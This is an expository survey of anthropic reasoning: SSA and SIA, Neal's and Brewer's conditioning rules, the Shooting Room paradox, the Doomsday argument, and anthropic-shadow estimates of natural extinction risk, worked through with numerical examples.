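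Bostrom rejects the narrowest possible reference class, which contains only observer-moments you can't tell apart from your own, because of a similar case in cosmology. Suppose the universe is so large that every possible observation is made by someone, if only by mistake. On one theory most observers see what we see, and on another only a few deluded ones do. Our observations should favour the first theory, but with the narrowest class they favour neither. So a usable reference class has to include some people you know you are not.

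### Being killed and never being born

In a variant of this case, the experimenter tosses the coin before anyone exists, then creates ten agents if it lands heads and only one if it lands tails. You find that you exist. SIA still gives heads a probability of 10/11, because there are ten people in your situation on heads and one on tails. But SSA now gives heads 1/2, because everyone who ever lives is in your situation on both hypotheses, so your evidence fits both equally well. Counting observer-moments doesn't change SSA's answer, since the proportion of moments like yours is the same on heads as on tails.

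SIA treats dead agents and agents who never existed alike, because neither group is in your situation now. SSA treats them differently, because its reference class includes agents who have died but not agents who never existed. If the coin lands tails and nine of the ten agents die, only a tenth of the class survives.

It is odd that this difference should matter so much, because we can turn one case into the other by degrees. Suppose that the ten agents live for some time before the toss, and we make this time shorter and shorter compared with the time that survivors have afterwards:

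| Time before the toss, compared with after | SIA | SSA, everyone who ever lived | SSA, observer-moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as long | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Equally long | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| A tenth as long | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| None, because nine are never created on tails | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If we count whole people, your credence in heads under SSA drops abruptly from 0.91 to 0.50 when the victims' lives shrink from a split second to nothing. Counting observer-moments instead makes the change gradual, but your credence then depends on how long other people lived before they died.

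A supporter of SSA can defend 1/2 in the case where the nine are never created by saying that somebody was going to exist either way. You do exist, so if the coin landed tails, you are the one agent it produced. But if the coin landed heads, ten people can each reason like this, and at most one of them would have existed if it had landed tails. The supporter can reply that each of the ten is saying only that if the coin did land tails, then they are the agent it produced. That is true, and it is a different claim from saying that they would have existed if the coin had landed tails.

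Counting people across repeated experiments does not show that SIA is right and SSA is wrong. If we run the creation experiment 1,000 times, about 5,000 people come into existence after heads and about 500 after tails, so 10 out of 11 people are right if they all guess heads. But if all 1,000 experiments really take place, everyone in them can belong to the same reference class, and then SSA gives 10/11, as SIA does. SSA gives 1/2 only when a single toss decides how many people there will ever be, and then there are no other experiments to count.

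But suppose a reporter interviews one randomly chosen person after each of the 1,000 experiments. About half of the people interviewed will exist because the coin landed heads. Each person is certain to be interviewed if the coin landed tails and has a 1 in 10 chance if it landed heads, so someone who starts with a credence of 10/11 in heads should lower it to 1/2 when interviewed. People who hold a credence of 1/2 without being interviewed are reasoning as though somebody had picked them at random from the people in their world.

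Neal proposes a test that resembles the comparison between the survivor and the bystander. If you and an intelligent friend have the same information and still disagree, at least one of you is probably reasoning badly. Suppose there are ten rooms with a watcher outside each. If a fair coin lands heads, the experimenter creates someone in every room, and if it lands tails, only in one room chosen at random. A watcher who opens her door and finds somebody inside should raise her credence in heads from 1/2 to 10/11, since her room was certain to have an occupant on heads and had a 1 in 10 chance on tails. The occupant uses SSA with only occupants in the reference class, so he stays at 1/2 and the two still disagree after sharing everything they know.

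The occupant and the watcher can agree if both put all the occupants and all the watchers into one reference class. Each should then have a credence of 11/13 in heads. But using this class also means that, before opening her door, the watcher should have given a fair coin only an 11/31 chance of heads, about 35%. She already knew that she was a watcher, and watchers make up 10 of the 20 people on heads and 10 of the 11 on tails. Under SIA she starts at 1/2, and she and the occupant both end up at 10/11.

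### The costs of SSA

Suppose that in the creation experiment, ninety other people live on a distant island however the coin lands, and you know you aren't one of them. If they belong to your reference class, people in your situation make up 10 out of 100 on heads and 1 out of 91 on tails, so your credence in heads should be 0.90. If they don't, it should be 0.50. If the islanders were chimpanzees instead, you would have to decide whether chimpanzees belong to your reference class before you could say how the coin probably landed.

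In *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, Bostrom accepts that contested members of the reference class can matter even to someone who knows she isn't one of them. He would leave out rocks, bacteria, buildings and plants, and he argues that differences of gender, genes or social status aren't enough to exclude anybody, but many cases in between remain open. He compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, about which reasonable people may also differ. Neal answers that a prior reflects beliefs about the world, whereas a reference class reflects at most an ethical judgement, which shouldn't affect what we believe about matters of fact. This seems right to me, at least for the islanders, since nobody's opinion about whether they count could be a clue to how the coin landed.

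SSA also makes credences depend on people who haven't been born. In the version where the experimenter kills nine agents on tails, suppose that each survivor will later have nine descendants. If the class is everyone who ever lives, it will contain 100 people on heads, including 10 original survivors, and 19 people on tails, including one original survivor. Your credence that the coin landed heads falls from 0.91 to 0.66, although the toss is over and the descendants don't exist yet. The Doomsday argument, which concludes from our place in history that humanity will probably end sooner than we thought, relies on the same effect.

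In a more extreme case, the only person in the world sees a boulder rolling towards her dog and thinks it has a 99.9% chance of hitting the dog. She owns a machine that can create a trillion people, and she firmly resolves to switch it on if the boulder hits. She will then be one of a trillion and one people if it hits, and the only person who ever existed if it misses. Under SSA with everyone in the reference class, she should now believe at odds of about a billion to one that the boulder will miss. Bostrom discusses similar cases and denies that they give anyone reason to believe in paranormal causation. He calls the results counterintuitive but not impossible to accept, and says that Leslie, who told the firing squad story, is willing to accept them.

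Bostrom would rather avoid them, and in *Observation Selection Theory* he does so by letting the reference class change with what a person knows. In his example, a machine tosses a fair coin in an empty world. On heads it creates one man with a black beard and one with a white beard, and on tails only a man with a black beard. Each man spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on. If all observer-moments belong to one class, a man who sees that his beard is black should have a credence of 1/3 in heads, because moments like his make up a quarter of all moments on heads and half on tails. If moments with different knowledge belong to different classes, his credence is 1/2 in the dark and stays at 1/2 when he sees that his beard is black.

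This is hard to reconcile with ordinary conditionalization. In the dark, he thought that if the coin had landed heads, his beard was as likely to be white as black. Seeing a black beard rules out half the ways heads could be true and none of the ways tails could be, yet his credence stays at 1/2. Bostrom replies that the man has also lost the information that he is now in the dark. But we lose information like that every minute, and we don't usually take it as permission to ignore what we have just seen. A class narrow enough to keep the man at 1/2 would also keep you at 1/2 when you saw your red coat. Bostrom says only that such a choice of class is permissible, and that people willing to accept the strange results may keep everyone in a single class.

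### The costs of SIA

The standard objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. In Neal's version, two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well. One implies that the universe contains about ten trillion intelligent species, and the other that it contains about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the first theory is a trillion times more likely. No experiment could realistically change the philosopher's mind, because the chance that the experimenters were careless or dishonest is surely greater than one in a trillion. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković argue that a defence of SIA by the physicist Ken Olum fails.

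SSA can lead to equally presumptuous conclusions. Suppose we know which planet is ours, and the larger universe's extra species all live on other planets. SIA then favours neither theory, because both imply the same number of observers in our situation. But under SSA, if the reference class includes all intelligent observers, we would make up a far smaller share of that class in the larger universe, so the philosopher should be almost certain that the universe is small.

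The objection also depends on what the philosopher believed beforehand. Suppose there are a trillion planets and each has an even chance of life, independently of the others. We would expect 500 billion of them to have life. Taking our own existence into account under SIA raises that by only half a planet, because we now know that our planet has life but have learned nothing about the rest. The enormous shift in the story comes from giving equal priors to two theories that each fix the number of species in the whole universe. Some real theories do this, so the objection doesn't disappear, but SIA doesn't automatically favour crowded universes.

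Neal thinks SIA is right when theories agree about the size of the universe but disagree about how densely observers are scattered in it. His example is a theory Marochnik proposed in 1983, that planets like Earth can form only in a certain ring of the galaxy. Suppose the ring contains a twentieth of the galaxy's stars, and we initially find this theory as plausible as one that allows such planets everywhere. Under SIA, the odds of the ring theory fall to 1 to 20, because it implies a twentieth as many observers. If we then find that the Sun is in the ring, which was certain on the ring theory and had a 1 in 20 chance on the other, the odds return to even. Under SSA alone, the odds start even, and the same finding raises them to 20 to 1 in favour of the ring theory.

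When the theories disagree about the size of the universe, Neal doesn't think the story supports any clear conclusion. The most extreme case is an infinite universe, which SIA seems to favour infinitely over any finite one. That is a serious problem. It gets worse when every remaining hypothesis puts infinitely many people in your situation, because the formula then gives no way to compare the hypotheses.

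### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal would replace both rules with full non-indexical conditioning, which requires no reference class. You condition on everything you know, however trivial, but in an impersonal form. Your evidence is that *someone* exists with exactly your memories, but not that you are that person.

To apply it to the ten agents, let ε be the tiny chance that any particular agent has exactly your memories. If n agents are in your situation, the chance that at least one of them has your memories is

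1 − (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>,

which is very close to nε when ε is small. If the coin landed heads, ten agents are in your situation, so the chance is about 10ε. If it landed tails, it is ε. Your credence in heads is therefore 10/11, whether the experimenter killed the other nine or never created them. This matches SIA, and so full non-indexical conditioning also leads to the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion.

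The approximation fails if duplicates are likely. Neal argues that this takes an unimaginably large universe, since he estimates that there are about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of human memories. But simple artificial cases are easy to describe, and *Anthropics*, a short post on the subject, uses one to show that the rule is inconsistent over time. Suppose the agents in your situation are perfect copies of each other, so that ε is 1. Somebody with your memories is then certain to exist on either hypothesis, and your credence in heads is 1/2. Now each agent privately tosses a fair coin several times and remembers the results:

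| Private tosses so far | ε | Credence that the experimenter's coin landed heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.91 |

Your credence rises by the same amount whatever results you get. You know this before the first private toss, so you violate the reflection principle. Anna had an excuse for violating it, because she might not live to hold the later credence, but here nobody dies between the tosses, so you are certain to hold yours.

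Brewer and colleagues object to Neal's rule for a different reason. They imagine Alice, who has spent her whole life in a cell and knows almost nothing about the universe. She starts with a prior that spreads her credence evenly over many orders of magnitude for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet, and another such prior for the chance that life leads to conscious observers. Under full non-indexical conditioning, her own existence should make her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. They find this inappropriate, and put back a term for selection:

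P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected, given that she exists).

They call this full indexical conditioning. The first factor is Neal's, and the second is 1 divided by the size of the reference class, as in SSA. The second factor means that, before looking at Alice's memories, we had no more reason to expect hers than anyone else's. It doesn't mean that anyone literally selects Alice. With both factors, Alice learns from her existence only that the universe was reasonably likely to produce at least one observer.

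In the ten-agent case, suppose the reference class is everyone who ever lived. If the experimenter kills nine agents on tails, the product is 10ε × 1/10 on heads and ε × 1/10 on tails, so your credence in heads is 10/11. If the experimenter never creates the nine on tails, the product is 10ε × 1/10 on heads and ε × 1 on tails, which are equal, so your credence in heads is 1/2. Both results are the same as under SSA.

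Brewer and colleagues improve on SSA by limiting the choice of class, which they say must be large enough for the question. If you want to know what happened to all ten agents, you can't use a class that contains only the survivors, which rules out the answer of 1/2 when the nine die. Their remark that someone who lives through a worldwide calamity has some evidence that many others did is based on the same principle. If you start with a uniform prior over the proportion of people who survived, your own survival raises the probability that more than half did from 1/2 to 3/4, but only if the class includes the dead.

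Brewer and colleagues also argue that enlarging the class doesn't affect any substantive conclusion, provided we describe the unknowns as proportions rather than numbers of people. This is less convincing for the creation experiment, where adding the ninety islanders to the class raised the credence in heads from 0.50 to 0.90. Full indexical conditioning gives exactly the same figures. Brewer and colleagues allow for an extra factor when the prior links one proportion to another. In the creation experiment, the coin determines how many agents there are and therefore their share of the population, so the proportions are completely linked and the extra factor accounts for the whole change.

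### Marbles instead of people

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that the underlying problem in all these puzzles is how to assign probabilities when we don't know how something was selected, and that none of them is really about observers. If you have a green ball that came from a group of either three or five thousand, and you don't know how you got it, you will probably guess that it came from the larger group. This guess uses the reasoning of SSA, even though nobody is sampling themselves.

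Statisticians have studied such problems for decades under the name of length-biased sampling. Suppose the gaps between buses are 8 minutes or 16 minutes, equally often. Someone who turns up at a random time is twice as likely to arrive during a long gap as during a short one. We can work out from this, without a theory of observers, that the average wait is 6 minutes and 40 seconds, which is longer than half the average gap (6 minutes).

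We can represent the ten agents the same way, with ten marbles in a bag. If a coin lands heads, all ten stay there, and if it lands tails, someone destroys nine at random. If you marked one marble before the toss and find it intact afterwards, your credence in heads should be 10/11. If you instead reach into the bag after the toss and take out a marble, your credence should stay at 1/2, since you were sure to find one either way.

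An agent who survives the toss is like the marked marble, because it was one of the ten beforehand and might not have survived. That is a good reason to prefer 10/11 in the killing case, and it doesn't depend on SSA or SIA. But if the toss determines how many agents are created, none of them can be marked in advance. Under SIA, an agent reasons as if it had been marked anyway, while under SSA it reasons as if it had been drawn from the bag after the toss.

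Burock thinks the presumptuous philosopher's case is clearly of the second kind. Burock's reasoning is that one universe or the other is already actual and you were guaranteed to observe yourself in it, so your existence is no evidence about which it is. The fact that one universe is already actual doesn't show this, because the prisoner's squad had also settled on its plan before it fired, and his survival was still evidence of what the plan was. Supporters of SIA deny that you were guaranteed to observe yourself. They agree that the smaller universe was bound to contain someone, but they see no guarantee that it would contain you.

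## How likely am I to die if most people in my position do?

In the ten-agent cases, a single coin toss decided what happened to everyone. John Leslie, who told the firing squad story, also devised the Shooting Room, a puzzle in which the danger keeps returning and threatens more people each time. Bartha and Hitchcock (1999) give it the following form in *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets*.

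An executioner calls one person into a room and rolls two fair dice. If they show a double six, he kills everyone in the room and the game ends. Otherwise he frees them and calls in a new group. The second group has nine people, the third has ninety, and each later group is ten times as large as the one before. Nobody has to enter twice, and the supply of people never runs out. George is in the room and doesn't know which round it is. How likely is he to die?

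### One in 36, or nine in ten?

George will die if and only if the next roll is a double six. The dice are fair, and neither the earlier rolls nor the number of people in the room can affect them. His chance of dying therefore seems to be 1 in 36.

But the game is practically certain to end, because the probability of never rolling a double six is zero. If it ends in the fourth round, for example, 1,000 people have entered and 900 of them die. The proportion who die is 90% if the game ends in any round after the first, and 100% if it ends in the first. Suppose George's mother, Tracy, hears that the game is over and that George was in it, but not whether he survived. Nine tenths of the people who entered are dead, and she has no reason to think George was luckier than the rest. So it seems that her credence in his death should be 0.9.

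Tracy knows that the game has ended and George doesn't. But George was already certain that it would end, and learning something one is certain of shouldn't change one's other credences.

Both numbers correctly describe the game. Bartha and Hitchcock point out that we can expect frequencies to match chances only if the cases are independent and the decision to stop doesn't depend on the results. In the Shooting Room, everyone in a group shares one roll, and the game always stops right after the worst result. Doctors face a similar problem when they end a drug trial early because the patients are doing badly. The puzzle is which of the two numbers George should believe.

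### A limited number of rounds

Eleven rounds would take ten billion people, more than are alive. If the executioner played on Earth, he would have to stop after at most ten rounds and let the last group go. He would have a 75% chance of getting that far without killing anyone.

The arithmetic is easier with a limit of three rounds. If he plays 46,656 games (36 × 36 × 36), these are the average results:

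| First double six | Games | People who enter | People who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1,296 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| Round 2 | 1,260 | 12,600 | 11,340 |
| Round 3 | 1,225 | 122,500 | 110,250 |
| None | 42,875 | 4,287,500 | 0 |
| Total | 46,656 | 4,423,896 | 122,886 |

For any limit, the average number of deaths divided by the average number of entrants is exactly 1/36, because on average 1/36 of the people who enter in each round die in it. *The Snake Eyes Paradox* (Reeves and Ivanhoe, 2023) proves the same result for a game in which each group is twice as large as the last. If the executioner picks people at random from a fixed population, this ratio is also George's probability of dying if he enters.

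The 90% figure is in the table too. About 136,000 people took part in games that ended with a double six, and 90% of them died. But those games had only 3% of all entrants. A higher limit makes safe games rarer but larger. With a limit of 200 rounds, only about one game in 280 is safe, but on average the safe games still have 97% of all entrants.

Being in the room is therefore strong evidence that the game is safe. With the limit of 200, George should put the chance of a safe game at 1 in 280 before the executioner calls him and at 97% afterwards. If he or Tracy then learns that the game ended with a double six, they should be very surprised and raise their credence in his death from 1/36 to 0.9. Their credences differ only when one of them has information the other lacks.

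*Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* (McCutcheon, 2018) quotes a version by William Eckhardt in which nobody dies and each entrant bets the house $100 that the dice won't show a double six. Every bet strongly favours the player, yet the house profits from every game that ends with a double six, since it collects from at least 90% of the players. If the number of rounds is limited, the house loses money on average, because it has to pay everybody when a game reaches the limit without a double six. To rule out such games, it would need an endless supply of customers and unlimited credit.

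### What goes wrong without a limit

If there is no limit, the expected number of entrants is

1 + 9 × (35/36) + 90 × (35/36)<sup>2</sup> + …

After the second term, each term is about 9.7 times the one before, so the sum is infinite. The expected number of deaths is also infinite, so dividing one by the other gives no answer.

George also can't be equally likely to be anyone in an infinite population. Suppose we number people in the order in which the executioner would call them. George's probabilities of having each number must add up to 1, but they would add up to zero if each were zero, and to infinity if each were the same positive number.

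George's chance of dying is 1/36 in every group if we sort the possibilities by the round in which he enters. It is at least 0.9 in every group if we instead sort them by the round in which the game ends and treat him as equally likely to be any of the entrants. His overall probability should be an average over the groups however we sort them, so the two results conflict. A limit removes the conflict by adding another group to the second sorting, the safe games, in which his chance of dying is zero.

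McCutcheon shows that the paradox depends on the expected number of entrants being infinite. If people instead survive only on a double six, the expected number is about 1.35. An entrant's chance of dying is then 35/36, and counting the dead among those who entered gives the same figure on average. With groups that grow tenfold, the two methods conflict only if each group has at least a 1 in 10 chance of surviving.

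Eckhardt answered that, before the roll, a player should have a credence of 1/36 in losing, and he seems to accept a credence of about 0.9 once the game is over. McCutcheon objects that this violates the reflection principle. Anna's excuse doesn't apply here, because in the betting version every player lives and knows that the game will end.

### Bartha and Hitchcock's two solutions

Bartha and Hitchcock's first solution is to drop the assumption that George is equally likely to have any place in the queue. The probabilities he assigns to the places must then eventually shrink for later places, so that they add up to 1. They prove that his credence in dying should be exactly 1/36 however the probabilities shrink. For each round, the chance that he enters and dies in it is 1/36 of the chance that he enters in it. Both chances now have finite totals over all the rounds, so his total chance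 of dying is 1/36 of his total chance of entering.

Suppose George thinks he is equally likely to be any of the first trillion people in the queue, and certain not to be further back. The first trillion people fill exactly 13 rounds, so the arithmetic is the same as for a game with a limit of 13. Once he is in the room, he should be 97% sure that the first double six will come after round 13, when he will be safely out. If Tracy hears only that the game is over, she learns nothing new, and her probability that George died should stay at 1/36. If she hears that it ended in round 10, her probability should rise to 0.9, and if it ended in round 20, she should be sure that he is alive.

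Bartha and Hitchcock are uneasy about this solution, because George knows nothing that would make an early place more likely than a late one. McCutcheon adds that if everyone in the queue has the same prior, a bookmaker can exploit them as a group. Suppose each person thinks they have a 1 in a million chance of being first. Ten million of them would each pay $1 for a ticket that pays $1 million if its holder is first. Each buyer thinks the price is fair, but together they pay $10 million and get back at most $1 million. This is a real problem, but it arises because the queue is infinite, not because George has made a mistake. Any ordinary prior that the whole queue shared would have the same problem, and no single buyer is sure to lose.

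Their second solution uses nonstandard analysis, which allows infinitely small numbers, to give George the same infinitesimal probability of having each place in the queue. The results match the values that a limited game approaches as its limit grows. George's credence in dying is 1/36 when he enters, and it should rise to 0.9 if he learns that the game has ended. Before he was called, he was certain that the game would end, but on entering the room he should lower that credence to 5/162, or about 3%. This fits the other figures, since 5/162 × 0.9 = 1/36. Conditionalization can't normally lower a credence of 1, but the normal rule doesn't apply when the event he learns about has zero or undefined probability, as being called from an infinite queue does here.

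The second solution implies that George should be 97% sure that a pair of fair dice, rolled for as long as it takes, will never show a double six. McCutcheon shows the problem by asking about the roll after George's. The chance that he survives and the next group dies should be 35/36 × 1/36, or about 1 in 37, but the second solution gives 1 in 360. In a game with a high limit, 1 in 360 is correct, because about 90% of entrants are in the last round allowed and no roll comes after theirs. Without a limit there is no last round, so nothing explains the lower figure. The second solution matches the known chance for George's own roll but not for the next one, which is a strong reason to prefer the first solution.

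### What SSA and SIA recommend

Suppose the self-sampling assumption's reference class contains only the people who enter the room. George weighs each possible length of the game by its chance, and within each game he is equally likely to be any of the entrants. His credence in dying is then

1/36 × 1 + 35/36 × 0.9 ≈ 0.90.

The blog post *Snake Eyes Paradox* and a correction in its comments show that the same method gives just over one half for the doubling game.

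This version of SSA gives 0.90 even to someone who knows that he is the first entrant. If the game ends with his roll, he is the only member of the reference class. If it ends one round later, he is one of ten, and if it ends a round after that, he is one of a hundred. Being first is therefore strong evidence for a short game, and on this view he should be 90% sure that a pair of fair dice is about to show a double six.

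SSA doesn't give this result if the reference class also includes everyone who might have entered but didn't, and the total number of people is fixed. The class is then the same size however long the game lasts, and in a game with a limit George's credence is 1/36. This reference class suits Leslie's story, because the executioner calls people who already exist. The figure of 0.90 is harder to avoid under SSA if the executioner creates each group just before he rolls and nobody else ever exists.

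The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each possible game by its number of entrants, which gives a 1/36 chance of dying whenever that number is limited. If there is no limit, the weights grow without bound, and SIA gives no answer for someone who doesn't know his round. But if George can count the people around him, he can work out his round. Every game that lasts that long has the same number of people in his situation, so SIA doesn't change the chances, and his credence that he will die is 1/36.

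| Approach | Limited game | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking probabilities for places in the queue | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| Equal infinitesimal probabilities | 1/36 | 1/36, or 0.9 on learning that the game has ended |
| SIA | 1/36 | 1/36 if he knows his round, otherwise undefined |
| SSA, fixed population | 1/36 | Undefined |
| SSA, entrants only | 0.08 with three rounds, 0.90 with 200 | 0.90 |

George's chance of dying would be 0.90 in a different game, where the executioner rolls the dice in advance until he gets a double six, and only then gives George a random place among the people who will enter. George would then be like the marble that someone took from the bag after the coin toss. Bartha and Hitchcock exclude this case by assuming that a person's place in the queue is independent of the dice.

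Leslie thought that George should expect disaster if the rolls were determined in advance, but not if they were truly unpredictable. Bartha and Hitchcock reply that George can't infer from determinism alone which outcome is determined. Even if the executioner has already rolled the dice, George's chance of dying is still 1/36, provided the results didn't influence when he would enter.

### The Doomsday argument

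The first entrant's reasoning under SSA is also the reasoning of the Doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived and Leslie developed. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) gives a simple example. Humanity has a 1/2 chance of dying out early, after 100 billion people have lived, and a 1/2 chance of dying out late, after 100 quadrillion. You learn that you are the 70 billionth person. Assuming you were equally likely to be any human who ever lives, the probability of having that birth rank was 1 in 100 billion given early extinction and 1 in 100 quadrillion given late extinction. The first probability is a million times the second, so you should now believe in early extinction at odds of a million to one.

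SIA cancels this shift exactly. Before you know your rank, SIA favours late extinction by a million to one, because there would be a million times as many people. Learning your rank then returns the odds to even. In general, if N is the number of people who will ever live and N is at least as large as your rank,

P(N | your rank) ∝ P(N) × N × 1/N = P(N).

*Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom 1996) describes a case in which this cancellation seems clearly right. Three buildings have one sleeping person on each of 100 floors, and a fourth has one on each of its first three floors only. An experimenter picks a building at random and wakes everyone in it. If you wake up, you should be 99% sure that you are in a large building, since the large buildings hold 300 of the 303 sleepers. When you find that you are on the second floor, you should return to 75%, because three of the four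 people on second floors are in large buildings. With doomsday reasoning, you would start at 75% and drop to 8%. Leslie replied that the case resembles ours only if the experiment happens just once. Bostrom answers that even then, billions of people exist outside the experiment, and they make a difference if they belong to the reference class.

Non-human observers can weaken the Doomsday argument even under SSA. Suppose your reference class includes 100 quadrillion aliens who will exist whatever happens to humanity. The class is then only about twice as large if humanity lasts as it is if humanity dies out early, so your birth rank favours early extinction by two to one instead of a million to one. With a hundred times as many aliens, your rank hardly favours early extinction.

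*Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson 2016) uses other civilisations to revive the doomsday argument in a form that SIA is supposed not to cancel. Suppose a given total number of observers is divided among civilisations of some typical size. The larger that size, the fewer civilisations there are, and the fewer observers have a birth rank as low as ours. Our rank is therefore evidence for smaller civilisations, whatever the total is. Simpson estimates the risk of global catastrophe at about 0.2% a year for the coming century. However, the argument assumes that there are fewer civilisations if they typically last longer. If the number of civilisations doesn't depend on how long they last, and all of them reach our rank, then the number of people with our rank doesn't depend on it either, and SIA cancels the shift towards smaller civilisations.

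Hanson's *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room* (1996) uses the Shooting Room as a counterexample to the Doomsday argument. If someone knows that fair dice will decide his fate, the fact that most people in his position die gives him no extra reason to fear. Leslie accepted that such knowledge would matter, but denied that we have it about humanity's future.

### Matching credence to known chance

Thomas's paper explains why knowing the chance that you will die should settle how confident you are that you will. It starts from David Lewis's Principal Principle, roughly that if you know the chance of something, your credence should equal it. The usual exception is when you know too much, for instance when you have already seen how a coin landed. Thomas argues that you can also know too little about who you are or what time it is. On Thomas's version, a known chance fixes your credence when, in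 each world your evidence leaves open, exactly one person at one time could be you now.

Someone who knows that they are the 70 billionth person meets this condition, whether humanity dies out early or late. Their credence in early extinction should therefore be 1/2, the known chance, so before they knew their rank, they should have favoured late extinction by a million to one. Thomas admits that this sounds ridiculous, but replies that not knowing where one is in history is a ridiculous position. He works back from what people should believe in ordinary life to what they should believe in that state of ignorance, the reverse of the Doomsday argument. Dieks (2007), without assuming SIA, likewise argues that people who forgot the date should change their credences drastically, and change them back on learning it. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every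 view except SIA has to accept the Doomsday argument. Thomas's principle isn't really an exception, because, like SIA, it favours larger populations when people don't know who they are.

From this principle Thomas derives a rule for people who can't tell which of several people they are. Their credence that they have some property should equal the expected number of people in their situation who have it, divided by the expected number of people in that situation. For George in a limited game, this is expected deaths divided by expected entrants, or 1/36. The rule fails if both numbers are infinite, but George doesn't need it if he knows who he is and which round he is in. The original principle then applies directly, and his credence should match the odds of the dice. The principle applies even if physics is deterministic, because Thomas counts a coin toss as having a 1/2 chance relative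 to an ordinary description of the toss.

The principle helps less with humanity's actual future, because nobody knows the chance of extinction. Someone could still judge early and late extinction equally likely before considering our birth rank, and then apply the Doomsday argument. Thomas answers that when people judge the danger of nuclear weapons or plagues, they already take for granted when in history they live. That includes their birth rank, so they shouldn't count it again.

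Thomas is least satisfied with the principle's treatment of duplicates. In a large enough universe, there may be people whose evidence is exactly like yours, so you can never tell which one you are. If there would be a million times as many duplicates under late extinction, then under the principle you should favour late extinction by a million to one, even though you know that early and late extinction have equal chances. Thomas accepts this implication. Duplicates make no difference to an ordinary coin toss or roll of the dice, as long as their expected number doesn't depend on the outcome.

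## Do societies that have survived underestimate their risks?

People estimating the chance that a supervolcano or an asteroid will wipe out humanity often begin by counting past eruptions and impacts. But the record can't include a catastrophe that permanently ended life on Earth, since nobody would be left to read it. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could discover for this reason. Several researchers have argued that this shadow makes Earth's history look safer than it was.

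### The case for a shadow

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, set out a simple model of the problem, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed it. Let P be the chance that a supervolcano erupts in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives if it does. Given that humanity is still here, the probability that there was an eruption is

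PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

"Anthropic Shadow" (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives the example of a catastrophe that has a 1/2 chance of happening in a million years and a 1/10 chance of being survived if it happens. Only 1 in 11 surviving societies would have the catastrophe in their past (0.05/0.55), so survivors who rely on their history will underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows as the event becomes more deadly, and the paper concludes that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

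They don't think this bias affects every hazard equally. Astronomers can look for asteroids with telescopes and count supernovae in other galaxies, and those counts hardly depend on what has happened to Earth. The bias should be worst for hazards that we know mainly from traces on Earth, such as supervolcanoes.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, consider events that could sterilise whole regions of space. The hardest to study is vacuum decay, in which empty space would collapse into a state of lower energy. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or observe that it had destroyed another region. They argue that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years doesn't rule out such a catastrophe every 10,000 years on average, because any observers would find themselves in a place that had escaped, however common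 the catastrophes were.

They therefore used the date of Earth's formation instead. If τ is the average time between catastrophes, a region of space survives until time t with probability e<sup>−t/τ</sup>. When τ is short, most observers should live on planets that formed early, because catastrophes would have destroyed most regions before later planets could form. Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they infer that τ is at least 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and at least 1.1 billion at 99.9%. They summarize the result as less than one such catastrophe per billion years.

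Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimate the total risk of extinction from natural causes. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, humanity's chance of lasting t years is e<sup>−μt</sup>. Our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. Surviving that long would be about a million times less likely if the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year than if it were almost zero, and about ten times less likely if it were 1 in 87,000. They conclude that the risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. If they start from the origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, the 1 in 87,000 figure becomes 1 in 870,000.

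They also checked whether an anthropic shadow could undermine these results. If a species needs a long time to develop science, any species that can study its own past will find a long history of survival. They modelled the development of science in four ways and found that the bias is usually small. If science can arise by chance at any time, a species in great danger that develops it will usually do so early, and so will find only a short history of survival. In that model, the bias can raise the limit from 1 in 14,000 to at most about 1 in 12,000. The bias becomes serious only if science takes an almost fixed time to develop. They find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

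### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

Thomas accepts the figure of 1/11 but not the conclusion that Ćirković and colleagues draw from it. If Jack knew that the chance of an eruption was 1/2 per generation, he should expect a record with an eruption in about one generation out of 11. But he knows only the record, and wants to work out the chance from it.

We can see the difference by counting planets. Suppose there are a million dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is 1/2 in each period, and a million calm ones, where it is 1/11. On both, each eruption has a 9 in 10 chance of ending all life. These are the average results after 11 periods:

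| | Dangerous planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still inhabited | 1,393 | 391,035 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 537 | 38,554 |

Ćirković and colleagues calculated that survivors on dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is 1/2 per period, find an average of one eruption in 11 periods. But almost 99% of the planets whose inhabitants find exactly one eruption in that time are calm, with a chance of only 1/11 per period. People with this record should therefore favour 1/11 over 1/2 by 72 to 1.

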